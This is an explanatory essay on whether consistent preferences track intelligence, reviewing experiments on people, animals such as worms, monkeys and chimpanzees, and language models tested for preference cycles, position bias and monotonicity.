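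People also seem to regard many of their inconsistencies as mistakes. In an experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), which Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues discuss, participants often violated rules of rational choice that they had said they wanted to follow. They settled 47% of these conflicts in favor of the rule and only 13% by giving up the rule. Coherence arguments predict this kind of self-correction.

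But it may depend on people seeing the conflict. In *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements* (2022), Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues showed 97 participants a random selection of their own earlier choices about sharing money with a friend and let them change any they liked. Their consistency did not improve. They were looking at one choice at a time, and a single choice can't reveal a contradiction, just as the food buyer couldn't find one by looking only at its May receipt.

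### How much can one test show?

A consistency test is a good measure of a person only if they get similar scores when they retake it. Nitsch and colleagues checked this in eight datasets with over 1,600 participants. They calculated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between people. By common standards, reliability below 0.5 is poor and reliability between 0.5 and 0.75 is moderate. When they compared two halves of the choices from the Dutch panel, the reliability of the CCEI was 0.503. For Kurtz-David's 33 participants, it was 0.183. When they retested some of their own participants after five months, it was 0.511.

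Changing the display also changed who looked consistent. The team gave people the same sharing problem as a graph, a slider and a list of bundles, and a person's consistency score in one format poorly predicted their score in another.

Unreliable scores make correlations look weaker than they are. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. If a consistency test has a reliability of 0.5 and an intelligence test 0.8, a true correlation of 0.3 will look like 0.19. So intelligence and consistency could be more closely related than the studies found. But Nitsch and colleagues attribute the low reliability mainly to most people being fairly consistent and differing little from one another. The average score for everyone predicted a person's next score better than that person's own previous score did. If people differ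 so little in consistency, there isn't much variation for intelligence to explain, at least in tests this easy.

It is also unclear whether consistency in an experiment carries over to ordinary life. Chen and colleagues had two years of supermarket records for their 1,055 shoppers, all of whom had bought both meat and vegetables every month. They treated each month's purchases as one choice from a budget, calculated a CCEI for each shopper and compared it with the shopper's score in the coin-flip task. The average scores were almost the same, 0.946 in the supermarket and 0.941 in the experiment, but the correlation between individual shoppers' two scores was close to zero.

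The kind of good being chosen explains only part of this. In a second experiment, 302 other customers made choices about risky accounts, sharing money with a stranger, and ham and tomatoes. Their consistency in one task correlated moderately or weakly with their consistency in another (0.25 to 0.41). The correlations were lower for consistency in supermarket purchases, at most 0.17 between different pairs of food categories and 0.11 to 0.19 between different pairs of years.

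One reason may be that supermarket records make it hard to separate coherence from stability. The choices in an experiment take a few minutes, but the supermarket purchases were spread over two years, and GARP tests them all against one unchanging set of preferences. Chen and colleagues found that shoppers favored vegetables more in spring, and that combining their spring and fall purchases produced slightly more inconsistency than combining two random sets of purchases of the same size. A shopper who wants stew in November and salad in April may be coherent within each month and still get a low score. The researchers also had to work out each shopper's budget and average prices from the receipts, whereas participants in the experiment could see theirs on the screen.

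Raven's scores did not predict consistency in the supermarket, but shopping frequency did. People who shopped on ten more days a month had a CCEI about 0.024 higher on average, after adjusting for age, education and income. Frequent shoppers may have learned what they like and what it usually costs, or people with settled habits may shop more often.

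## Why simple animals can look more rational than people

Hardly anyone chooses with perfect consistency across many budgets, yet worms with only 302 neurons have passed a version of this consistency test. In 2013 the psychologist Keith Stanovich argued that animals with simple minds can follow the rules of rational choice more easily because they notice less about each option. On his view, people break the rules partly because they take more into account.

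### How noticing more can cause inconsistency

The rules require an agent to treat the same option in the same way wherever it appears. This is easy for an agent that responds only to the option itself. If the food buyer cares only about price, it will treat a $3 box of eggs the same no matter who sells it or what else is on the shelf. A buyer that cares about fairness may refuse to pay $3 to a shopkeeper who charges the neighbors $2. One that is prone to regret may like the eggs less if a better box has just sold out, and one that attaches meaning to its purchases may pay extra for local eggs to express loyalty to its town. Someone who records only the item and its price will think that these buyers contradict themselves.

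Stanovich also describes a conflict that he expects to affect people more than simpler animals. People can have preferences about their own preferences. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette and also wish not to want one. If the smoker acts on the craving on some days and on the wish on others, their choices will be inconsistent.

The ultimatum game shows how a social feature can make sense of choices that look contradictory. A proposer suggests how to split some money, and if the responder rejects the split, both get nothing. Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007), in *Chimpanzees Are Rational Maximizers in an Ultimatum Game*, describe an earlier experiment with people in which the proposer had only two splits to choose from, one of which always gave the proposer 8 units and the responder 2. People rejected this offer most often when the alternative was an equal split, and hardly ever when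 the alternative was for the proposer to keep everything.

Suppose a responder rejects $2 when the proposer could have offered $5, but accepts $2 when the proposer had no better offer to make. If we look only at the money, she prefers nothing to $2 in the first case and $2 to nothing in the second. Now suppose she counts money at face value but subtracts $3 if the proposer passed up an equal split. The offer is then worth −$1 to her in the first case and $2 in the second, while rejecting it is always worth $0, so a single utility function explains both choices.

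Adding features can make any behavior look coherent, so a new feature should also predict choices it wasn't invented to explain. For example, if a coin flip picks the split, nobody has slighted the responder, so she should take the $2.

Regret can produce a cycle that is harder to explain away. Suppose a roll of a die decides what each of three raffle tickets pays:

| Ticket | Roll of 1 or 2 | Roll of 3 or 4 | Roll of 5 or 6 |
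|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 | $2 | $3 |
| B | $2 | $3 | $1 |
| C | $3 | $1 | $2 |

An agent that cares only about prizes and their odds will like the tickets equally, because each gives an equal chance of $1, $2 and $3. But suppose the agent also compares its prize with what the other ticket would have paid, and minds missing out on $2 once more than it minds missing out on $1 twice. If it takes B over A, it misses out on $2 when the roll is 5 or 6. If it takes A over B, it never misses out on more than $1, so it prefers A. By the same reasoning, it prefers B to C, and C to A.

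Relabeling the options as "A when B was available" and so on would remove the contradiction on paper, but a simple money pump could still work on the agent. At a cent a swap, the agent with the raffle tickets would pay three cents to get its own ticket back. The responder who resents unfair offers, by contrast, knows what she is paying for when she gives up $2.

### How a worm passes the test

Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, tested worms for violations of GARP, the rule against contradictory purchases. They clamped each worm by its middle at the border between two streams of liquid, so that its head could swing from one to the other. Worms grow quickly on the bacteria in one stream and a little more slowly on those in the other. A worm swallows by pumping its throat, and a pump used on one food couldn't be used on the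 other. Diluting a food acted as a price increase, because each pump then brought in fewer bacteria.

The worms responded to these prices much as shoppers do, spending a larger share of their pumps on the better food when it was relatively cheap. When the researchers diluted the better food enough, the worms spent most of their pumps on the worse one. Across seven combinations of prices, their average choices never violated GARP.

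This result is weaker than it seems. Each worm faced only one combination, for 12 minutes, so no individual worm could make inconsistent choices. The test was also easy, since simulated worms that divided their pumps at random passed it 87% of the time. The researchers therefore fitted a curve to the worms' choices and used it to predict their choices under a harder set of eleven budgets, which random choosers pass only 6% of the time. The predicted choices also passed.

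But the shape of the curve practically guaranteed this. Katzen and colleagues prove that with two goods, an agent can't violate GARP if it always spends a larger share of its budget on a good as that good becomes relatively cheaper. The food buyer with the contradictory baskets did the opposite, spending $50 of its $60 on rice in May, when rice cost twice as much as pasta, and only $10 in June, when rice cost half as much as pasta.

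A worm could follow this rule by cutting short the swings of its head toward the less attractive side, which is roughly the mechanism the researchers propose. This kind of coherence takes very little intelligence, because the worm wouldn't need to rank baskets of food or remember its earlier choices.

It is also unclear what the worms' coherent choices achieve. The researchers considered whether worms maximize the total amount they eat, the amount of the better food, or a simple measure of growth. A worm pursuing any of these goals would have kept its head almost entirely in one stream at most food densities, but the worms generally fed from both.

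Worms are also less consistent in other tests. Katzen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which worms chose between pairs of attractive odors. The worms' preferences were mostly transitive, but there were many exceptions, and adding a third option sometimes changed which of the first two they preferred.

### Monkeys and people on similar tests

Monkeys allow a closer comparison with people because researchers can give both nearly the same choices. Pastor-Bernier, Plott and Schultz (2017) studied monkeys choosing between bundles of drinks. *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves* describes a setup in which two macaques saw two bundles at a time, each containing the same two drinks in different amounts. The monkeys had to weigh more of one drink against less of the other. *Comparing utility functions between risky and riskless choice in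 rhesus monkeys* summarizes the finding as "well-ordered preferences for multi-component options".

Gambles are a harder test. *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom* (Ferrari-Toniolo, Bujold and colleagues, 2021) found that monkeys satisfied continuity, one of the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Monkeys do less well on independence, which says that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, should not change which one is preferred. In the thousands of choices covered by *Risky choice*, three monkeys seldom reversed a preference outright, but the strength of their preferences often shifted when it should have stayed the same, about as often and as much as in people. *Systematic comparison of risky choices in humans and monkeys* (Seak, Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues, 2023) compared the two species directly and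 also found similar choices.

These findings limit how much Stanovich's argument can explain. Monkeys gambling for drinks probably aren't thinking about fairness or what their choices symbolize. In *Risky choice*, a model in which the monkeys overweighted some probabilities and underweighted others fit their behavior best. The same model is a standard explanation of people's violations of independence, so at least some human inconsistency may come from a way of handling risk that we share with other primates.

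The monkeys had made the same kinds of choices thousands of times, and this practice may be why they reversed so few preferences. People in experiments usually make only a few dozen choices.

### Do chimpanzees refuse unfair offers?

Chimpanzees are the best-known example of an animal that looks more rational than people. In the standard ultimatum game, human proposers typically offer 40–50% of the money, and responders routinely reject offers below 20%. Jensen and colleagues had 11 chimpanzees play for raisins. The proposer chose one of two trays by pulling it halfway toward the cages. The responder could accept the offer by pulling the tray the rest of the way, or reject it by doing nothing for a minute.

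As in the earlier experiment with people, one tray always held 8 raisins for the proposer and 2 for the responder. When the other tray held 5 for each, proposers still chose the 8/2 split 75% of the time, and responders rejected it 5% of the time. When the other tray held nothing for the responder, responders rejected the 8/2 split 14% of the time. The difference between these rejection rates could easily be due to chance, and it is the opposite of the pattern in people. The chimpanzees seemed to care how many raisins they got, but not what else the proposer could have chosen.

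Proctor, Williamson and colleagues (2013), in *Chimpanzees Play the Ultimatum Game*, doubt that the animals understood the task. The responders accepted 56% of the offers that gave them nothing, which is odd for an animal supposedly maximizing its food. A chimpanzee also had to sit still in front of visible raisins to refuse an offer. In an experiment the paper cites, most people also accepted low offers when they had to wait a minute to refuse.

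Their own version replaced the trays with tokens. One token gave each player three pieces of food, and the other gave the proposer five and the responder one. The proposer passed a token to the responder, who could accept by handing it to the experimenter. When the responder had no say, all four proposers preferred the selfish token. When they needed the responder's cooperation, all four chose the equal token more often.

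This is evidence that proposers took their partner's power into account. It doesn't show that chimpanzees will give up food to punish unfairness, because no responder refused an offer in this experiment either, though one spat water at her partner three times. The proposers may have expected trouble, or working with a partner may have made them more generous.

Later experiments gave chimpanzees a better reason to refuse. Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano (2021), in *Chimpanzees and bonobos use social leverage in an ultimatum game*, tested six chimpanzees and three bonobos. In some sessions, a responder could turn down an offer of one piece of food and take two from elsewhere, leaving the proposer with none. Responders used this option to reject unequal offers, and proposers made fairer ones. In *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game*, Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun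 (2024) also found that proposers raised their offers when two of them competed for the same responder. A self-interested animal would do the same in both cases. The apes understood something about bargaining, but there is still little evidence that they will give up food to punish an unfair offer.

Even if chimpanzees really don't care about fairness, that would make their preferences narrower than people's, not more coherent. A person who turns down $2 out of resentment has one more concern than a chimpanzee that takes the raisins, and both can be consistent. The people in these games look irrational only if we assume that money is all they want.

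Symbolic meaning may also make people look less rational than simpler animals. People can take a high price as a sign of quality or status, and they often value a product more because it is expensive, even when the price is arbitrary. *Capuchin monkeys do not show human-like pricing effects* describes seven monkeys that bought treats with tokens. At first they had no clear favorite between two brands. Once one brand became cheaper, they chose it 70–98% of the time, so they had clearly noticed the price. But the experiments gave no sign that the monkeys valued the expensive brand more for its price, which they seem to have treated only as a cost.

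### Simple animals can be inconsistent too

Some very simple organisms make inconsistent choices, which suggests that simplicity does not protect animals from inconsistency. Shafir (1994) found cycles in the choices of some honey bees choosing between artificial flowers that differed in how much nectar they held and how deep it was. Latty and Beekman (2011) tested a slime mould, a single cell with no neurons that seeks rich food and avoids light. Its preferences contained no cycles, but its preference for one food grew stronger when the researchers added a third, worse food.

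Concern for fairness can't explain either result. The bees had to weigh nectar against depth, and the slime mould food against light. Having two features to trade off seems enough to cause inconsistent choices, provided the agent compares options with each other instead of giving each a fixed value. This supports part of Stanovich's argument, since an agent that noticed only nectar would have nothing to trade off. But it suggests that inconsistency begins in agents far simpler than people.

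The evidence on sunk costs doesn't fit a simple trend either. An agent is sensitive to sunk costs if it sticks with something because of what it has already spent and can't get back. Sweis and colleagues (2018) gave mice, rats and people similar tasks in which they waited for rewards (food for the rodents, short videos for the people) and could give up at any time. In all three species, the longer an individual had already waited, the more likely it was to keep waiting, even when the time left was the same. Time spent deciding whether to accept the wait had no such effect.

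The philosopher António Zilhão, in *Cognition and Rationality*, objects to the evolutionary reasoning behind Stanovich's view. As he reconstructs it, natural selection makes animals behave in ways that help them reproduce, and this normally makes their choices consistent. On this reasoning, people are the exception, and because their complexity sets them apart, it must cause their inconsistency. Zilhão replies that people aren't an exception, because biologists have also found inconsistent choices in other animals and have explained how some of those choices help the animals reproduce.

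Hunger is one such explanation. In a 2004 experiment by Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, which Zilhão cites, adding an inferior option changed how starlings chose between two others. This seemingly irrational effect appeared or disappeared depending on whether the extra option had also changed the birds' physical state. A hungry bird and a full one may reasonably want different things. Accounting for hunger makes sense of the starlings' choices, just as considering the proposer's alternatives made sense of the human responder's.

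Zilhão warns that calling an animal consistent becomes trivial if biologists always redefine the options until its choices fit together. The same is true of people. If we count a starling as rational once we allow for its hunger, we should also count a person as rational once we allow for their sense of fairness. Otherwise we are correcting only the animal's choices before comparing the two.

### Is there a trend across species?

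The evidence doesn't show that consistency rises or falls with intelligence across species. Passing a test means little unless we know how easy the test is to fail. Random choosers usually passed the worms' test, which had seven budgets, whereas nobody in Kurtz-David's brain-scanning experiment passed a test with 108. Each of those people also had to be consistent with their own earlier choices, while the worms only had to be consistent on average. So these results don't show that worms are more coherent than people.

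The most informative comparisons give different species similar tasks, and they have mostly found similar behavior. Monkeys and people violate the independence axiom to about the same degree, and mice, rats and people all respond to sunk costs. These comparisons cover only a few species and two kinds of inconsistency, and the monkeys' thousands of practice trials could hide a real difference between them and people. Still, the results are evidence against a strong trend in either direction.

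A fairer comparison would test individuals, give each species the same number of choices, and compare every score with what random choices would produce. It would also use options that differ in several ways that matter to the animal. This last condition is the hardest to meet, because a monkey choosing between two drinks may care only about the drinks, while a person may also think about calories, politeness and what the experimenter expects.

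Stanovich's argument is easier to test within one species. If people are inconsistent because they register so much context, they should become more consistent when an experimenter removes some of that context, for example by using a coin flip to set the offer in an ultimatum game. Inconsistencies that remain, such as violations of independence in simple gambles, would need another explanation.

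## Do language models' preferences become more consistent with capability?

Language models are easier to compare than worms and monkeys because researchers can give each of them the same written options. In two experiments with about 20 models each, the more capable models made contradictory choices less often. But part of the difference seems to come from random errors and a tendency to pick the first option, and neither experiment shows that capability was the cause.

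### How researchers measure a model's preferences

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a language model two outcomes at a time, labeled A and B, and asked which it preferred. This is called a forced choice, because the model has to answer with a single letter and can't say that it has no preference.

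The researchers asked about each pair of outcomes 20 times, ten times in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. They repeated the question because a language model normally picks its words partly at random and may answer differently the next time. They switched the order because some models tend to say "A" (or "B") whatever the options are.

A list of 500 outcomes contains 124,750 pairs. To save money, the researchers asked about roughly 9,000 of them, concentrating on outcomes that seemed close in value or that they had rarely compared. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) used the same method on 144 scenarios, a list short enough to cover all 10,296 pairs ten times each.

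The next step is to turn these answers into utilities. Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, a statistical model in which the utility of an outcome fluctuates from one choice to the next. Each outcome x has a mean μ(x), which is how much the agent likes it on average, and a variance σ²(x), which is how much that liking fluctuates. In each choice, the agent picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability that it picks x over y is

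Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the chance that a random draw from a standard bell curve falls below z.

Suppose the food buyer is a language model, rice has a mean of 1, pasta has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 1. The gap between the means is 1, and the square root of 1 + 1 is about 1.41. Dividing the gap by 1.41 gives 0.71, and Φ(0.71) is 0.76, so the buyer picks rice 76% of the time. If the means were equal, it would pick rice half the time, and if rice's mean were 3 higher than pasta's, it would pick rice 98% of the time.

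The researchers find the means and variances that best fit the language model's answers, then check whether these values predict its answers about pairs left out of the fit. If they do, the language model is behaving as if it had one ranking of the outcomes, plus some noise.

Noise alone can produce cycles. If potatoes have a mean utility of −1 and a variance of 1, and we ask the buyer about each of the three pairs once, its answers will form a cycle about 10% of the time, even though its average utility is highest for rice and lowest for potatoes. If the fluctuations were half as large, cycles would appear less than 1% of the time. So a model with fewer cycles may have the same preferences as before and make fewer decision errors. Asking about each pair 20 times removes much of this noise but not all.

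### Fewer cycles in more capable models

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 language models and compared the results with the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They posted their results in February 2025 and revised some of them for the conference version later that year. The table gives the correlations with MMLU scores.

| Measure | February 2025 | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| How often preferences form a cycle (logarithm) | −0.79 | −0.79 |
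| Decisiveness | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Misfit of the utility model | −0.77 | not given |
| Accuracy of the utility model | not given | 0.76 |
| Departure from expected utility | −0.91 | −0.87 |

Decisiveness is the average share of answers that go to whichever outcome the model favors in a pair. For GPT-4o, one of the most capable models in the study, it was 90.3%. A simulated model that answered at random scored 58.7%, because 20 random answers rarely split exactly ten and ten. The fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's preferences on pairs left out of the fitting, and 50.3% of the random model's.

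Although the rate of cycles fell below 1% in the largest models, GPT-4o's was about 2.5%. That is still far from random.

The first three measures in the February results are not independent evidence. If a model's choices become less noisy, they will be more decisive, contain fewer cycles and fit a utility function better, even if the model's underlying ranking stays the same. The correlations could therefore arise because more capable models have fewer contradictions in their underlying preferences, or only because their choices are less noisy.

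The list of outcomes also makes consistency fairly easy. Most models should rank a kayak above an asteroid strike, and preferences among outcomes that differ so much in value almost never form a cycle. A list of 500 similar items, such as kitchen gadgets, would be a harder test.

The expected utility results add a test of how a model combines outcomes with probabilities. The researchers fitted a utility to each gamble from the model's choices, as they did for other outcomes, and compared it with the gamble's expected utility. For example, if a model's utilities are 1 for $100 and −1 for $0, a coin flip between them has an expected utility of 0. If the utility fitted from the model's choices is 0.6, the gap is 0.6. These gaps were smaller in models with higher MMLU scores.

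The same was true, though less strongly, when the researchers did not state the odds. For example, a capable model's utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average of its utilities for the individual candidates, weighted by their chances. But the larger models discounted delayed money hyperbolically, as people tend to, so they did not come closer to every textbook ideal.

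### Can researchers find utilities inside a model?

As a language model reads a text, it computes long lists of numbers. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes, which are weighted sums of these numbers, to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), the probes predicted the model's choices little better than chance. In one with 70 billion, they predicted choices nearly as accurately as utilities fitted directly to those choices.

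This suggests that large models compute something like the value of an outcome when they read about it. But a probe shows only that the information is present. A model that has learned from millions of people's opinions may represent how much most people would like a kayak, and the probe could be detecting that. To show that a model bases its choices on the information the probe detects, researchers would have to alter that information and see whether the choices changed.

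The team also checked whether preferences stay stable when the wording changes. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini gave similar utilities in seven languages, with typos, with different labels for the options, and after long passages of unrelated programming work. However, the team compared whole lists of utilities. Two lists that both put the asteroid at the bottom and $500,000 near the top will correlate well even if many preferences between options with similar utilities have reversed.

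Stated preferences are also more informative if they predict what a model does elsewhere. The researchers asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked models about saving different numbers of people or animals, again in both orders, and checked whether saving more of the same group always had a higher utility. The average rank correlation between number and utility was 0.9998, where 1 is a perfect match. But when they tried to use the models' preferences to motivate better work, they found no reliable effect.

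### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models from ten providers start whichever task they chose, whereas nothing happened after the model chose in the experiments with kayaks and asteroids. In one experiment, a model chose between two questions and answered the one it picked. Most of the questions came from the website Quora. In another, a model chose between two work assignments from different industries and started on one. The researchers cut off the work assignments after 300 tokens (a few paragraphs), but the models didn't know this when they chose.

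A model may not give anything up by doing a task, so the comparison with a person spending money is imperfect. But the choice determined what the model did next, so it is closer to the food buyer's purchases than a stated preference would be.

The researchers sorted 200 questions into ten categories and compared 900 pairs of questions from different categories. They did the same with 180 work assignments from nine industries, which gave 720 pairs. Many of the models scored near the maximum on MMLU, so the researchers measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, on which the models ranged from 12 to 57.

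On the Quora questions, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. Their preferences were also stronger, with correlations of 0.51 for questions and 0.55 for work assignments. The experiment thus reproduced the main pattern in Mazeika and colleagues' results with different models, different options and a different measure of capability. (The models also showed a growing aversion to tedious tasks, which concerns what they want more than how consistently they want it.)

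Wang and colleagues counted cycles in the models' raw choices, putting each pair in a random order and not averaging over both orders. Under this method, the choices of a model that always picks the first option are effectively coin flips, and they will form cycles in about a quarter of triples. A model that simply favors one position could therefore look as if it had chaotic preferences about the questions.

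To check, the researchers removed every model that chose the option in its favorite position at least 76% of the time when the options were otherwise equal. For the Quora questions, this left 14 models and a correlation of −0.60. The correlation weakened further, to −0.43, when they compared only the models' ranks, and could then be due to chance. For the work assignments, 13 models remained, and their correlation of −0.25 was not distinguishable from zero.

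With so few models, though, a correlation of −0.25 is compatible with values from about −0.70 to 0.35. The check also removed five of the eight least capable models, and narrowing the range of capability usually weakens a correlation. The check therefore shows that position bias could account for much of the apparent trend on work assignments, but not that capable models are no more coherent there. Asking every question in both orders would have been a better solution, because it keeps the biased models in the comparison.

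### Does favoring the first option count as incoherence?

Position bias can be very large. Llama 3.3 70B was 257 times as likely to pick the first of two work assignments as the second when it otherwise preferred them equally, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favored the second. A model's bias can also depend on the kind of options it is comparing. DeepSeek V3 strongly favored the second of two Quora questions but had almost no position bias between work assignments.

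Wang and colleagues count cycles caused by position bias as incoherence because the choices contradict each other whatever the cause. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models often express indifference through this bias when the question doesn't allow a tie. Offered a choice between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked option A, the first one listed, in both orders. It took the money in both orders when the amount was raised to $10,000, and took the car when it was lowered to $1,000. Across many models, counting "always A" as a tie also made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices.

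In the example, GPT-4o's bias no longer decided its choice when the difference in value was large, but this doesn't show that GPT-4o liked $3,000 and the car equally. If it did, an extra $50 should have been enough for it to choose the money. If it still picked A in both orders at $3,050, that would suggest a gap in its preferences, like the food buyer's inability to weigh the hens' welfare against buying locally. Averaging over the two orders records equal preference and a gap alike as a tie, so it can make incomplete preferences look complete.

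The bias toward the first option matters if it can override a preference, but not if it only breaks ties. A shopper who takes the left of two identical egg cartons is not being inconsistent, and a trader can't profit from the habit. But if the food buyer takes the first option even when it prefers the second, the trader can list "potatoes, and you pay $1" ahead of "keep your rice". The buyer would lose money even if its preferences among foods had no cycle.

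It therefore makes sense to count a strong position bias as a defect in an agent's choices but to measure it separately from cycles in what the agent wants. An agent with this bias resembles the person in the coin-flip experiment who put everything in the left-hand account, except that this person's choices happened to be consistent. A decline in position bias would be an improvement, and would fit the error hypothesis, in which intelligence reduces people's mistakes without changing their preferences.

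### One noisy ranking or several?

Position bias does not explain all the cycles. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models to compare 50 items in each of four areas: jokes, moral dilemmas, the populations of cities and the half-lives of isotopes. They asked each question in both orders and four wordings, and repeated it. Then they tested whether a single ranking plus noise could explain the answers.

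If noise affects every item in the same way, choices should follow a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. For example, if a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time, because the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two. The models broke this rule more often than expected by chance, even among answers with the same wording and order.

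This result does not by itself rule out Mazeika and colleagues' version of the Thurstonian model, which lets each outcome have its own variance. If a language model's liking for C varies a lot, it might pick A over B almost every time but A over C only 70% of the time. But that version can't produce a cycle that persists however often we repeat the questions, because the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time.

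Chawla and colleagues give an example of a cycle in the moral dilemmas, where a runaway car must hit one of two people. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

They suggest that a model may hold several rankings and use different ones on different occasions. Even if each ranking is consistent, their average can contain a cycle, as Alice, Bob and Carol's votes on dinner did. A statistical model with several rankings often predicted new answers better than one with a single ranking. On the moral dilemmas, DeepSeek-R1 14B needed the equivalent of nearly five rankings, while Gemma 4 31B needed only one. Gemma needed about three for the jokes.

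Different rankings don't necessarily reflect different values. Two of the models needed more than four rankings to account for their answers about the half-lives of isotopes, which have right answers, so some of the variety probably comes from different ways of guessing. Seven models of 7 to 35 billion parameters are too few to show whether more capable models need fewer rankings. But if a model does use several rankings, its average over many answers can look stable even though each user gets an answer based on only one ranking.

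### What can a correlation between models show?

All the trends with capability compare different models, which also differ in size, data and training. Wang and colleagues repeated their analysis with six other measures, including the model's release date. Newer models had fewer cycles on the Quora questions, with a correlation of −0.69, about the same as for the intelligence index. Anything developers have changed over the years could therefore be causing the trend, and the researchers explicitly decline to say which variable is responsible.

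The models are also not independent of each other. Mazeika and colleagues used seven sizes of Qwen2.5 and nine versions of Llama in most of their experiments. Models in one family tend to share data and training methods, so 23 models provide fewer than 23 independent observations. But a trend within the Qwen2.5 family, which ranges from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, would be better evidence about the effect of size than a trend across all 23 models.

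The exam and the preference test may also depend on the same basic skill, since both require a model to read labeled options and reply with a letter. A model that always answered "A" would get about a quarter of MMLU's four-option questions right and would seem indifferent between every pair of outcomes. The models in the study mostly scored between 50% and 90%, so none was that bad, but a milder version of the problem could lower both scores.

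Even if capability does cause coherence, the models' consistency was probably already present after training, rather than produced by correcting contradictions during the test. Each question was separate, so a model choosing between pasta and potatoes had no record of having just chosen rice over pasta. Greater knowledge could make preferences more consistent. For example, a model's verdict on a carbon tax may vary less if it has learned more about what the tax does. Training that rewards consistent behavior could have the same effect. Either explanation could hold even if no one ever exploited a model's cyclic preferences.

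The effect of capability is also hard to separate from that of reasoning, because many of the most capable models think before they answer. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, models that always or sometimes reasoned had much smaller position biases than those that never did. On the work assignments, a model with the reasoning group's average bias would pick its favored position about 64% of the time when the options were equally attractive, compared with 92% for the other group. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found strong bias in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, and almost none in models that think at length, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode.

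But reasoning models usually differ from the others in more than their reasoning. A cleaner comparison tests the same model with and without reasoning. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, did this with four models of 8 or 9 billion parameters by telling them to explain their thinking before choosing. The models' choices generally became less random, but position bias, the effect of which option came first, became stronger in all four. In Qwen 3 it also switched direction, and in Llama 3.1 the estimate rose from 0.17 to 2.63, where 0 means no bias.

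## Tests that find inconsistency in capable models

More capable language models form fewer preference cycles when they choose between fixed outcomes. But several experiments from 2026 found a good deal of inconsistency in capable models by making the outcomes slightly better or worse, reversing their order, adding an extra option, or checking whether the models acted on their choices.

### Making an outcome better or worse

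Suppose the food buyer prefers eggs from hens in a large barn to a bag of organic tomatoes. Eggs from hens on an open pasture should be at least as attractive, so the buyer should prefer those to the tomatoes too. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested language models for this kind of consistency. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and turned each into a "ladder" of seven versions, from worst to best, with the original in the middle. The models then chose between each version and each of 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair, with ten in each order.

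Each pairing of a ladder with a fixed statement gives a curve of seven numbers. For example, the seven versions, from worst to best, might win 2, 4, 7, 10, 13, 15 and 18 of their 20 choices. This curve passes the test because it never falls. If the fifth version won only 9 times, the curve would fail, because the fourth version, which is worse, won 10. The researchers call the share of curves that pass "strict monotonicity".

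They tested several models both with and without a reasoning mode, in which a model writes out its thinking before it answers. Across the 16 configurations, 59.5% of curves passed on average. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 did best, at 80.1% with reasoning. Without reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano scored 25.3%, the larger GPT-5.4 Mini 54.1% and the full-size GPT-5.4 only 41.3%. Llama 3.1 8B, a much less capable model, scored 60.0%. But developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of size.

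When the models chose directly between two versions from the same ladder, they picked the one the researchers considered better 97% of the time, so they didn't fail because they disagreed with that ranking. A model that fails the test may therefore have cyclic preferences, such as preferring pasture eggs to barn eggs, barn eggs to tomatoes, and tomatoes to pasture eggs.

### Small dips and flat curves

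Under strict monotonicity, any dip counts as a failure, however small. Imagine an agent whose chances of choosing the seven versions are 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90%. It has a single consistent ranking, but if it made each choice at random with those chances, its curve would pass only about 40% of the time. Ajayi and colleagues reduced this problem by setting the models to always give their most likely answer, so random variation probably doesn't explain most of the failures. But a model that finds two options almost equally good may still change its answer when their wording or order changes.

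The lowest score shows how harsh the test can be. A version of GLM-4.5 trained only to predict text passed on 10.1% of its curves. Yet it scored 0.964 out of 1, the second-highest result, on a separate measure of how closely the curves followed a trend in one direction. The researchers read this model's choices from the exact probabilities it gave to each answer. These are rarely equal, so even a tiny dip counts as a failure. Without this model, the average pass rate is 62.8%.

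Flat curves have the opposite problem, because they always pass. If the food buyer would take any eggs over a paper bag, all seven versions win 20 times out of 20. Those choices are coherent, but a buyer that ignored the hens' living conditions would produce the same curve. Opus 4.6's curves were "notably flat". With reasoning, only 58.0% of them showed a statistically clear trend, the lowest share of any configuration. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning passed far less often but showed a clear trend in 86.1% of its curves. Across the 16 configurations, the correlation between the pass rate and the share of curves with a clear trend is about −0.54, so the models that passed more often tended to show fewer clear trends.

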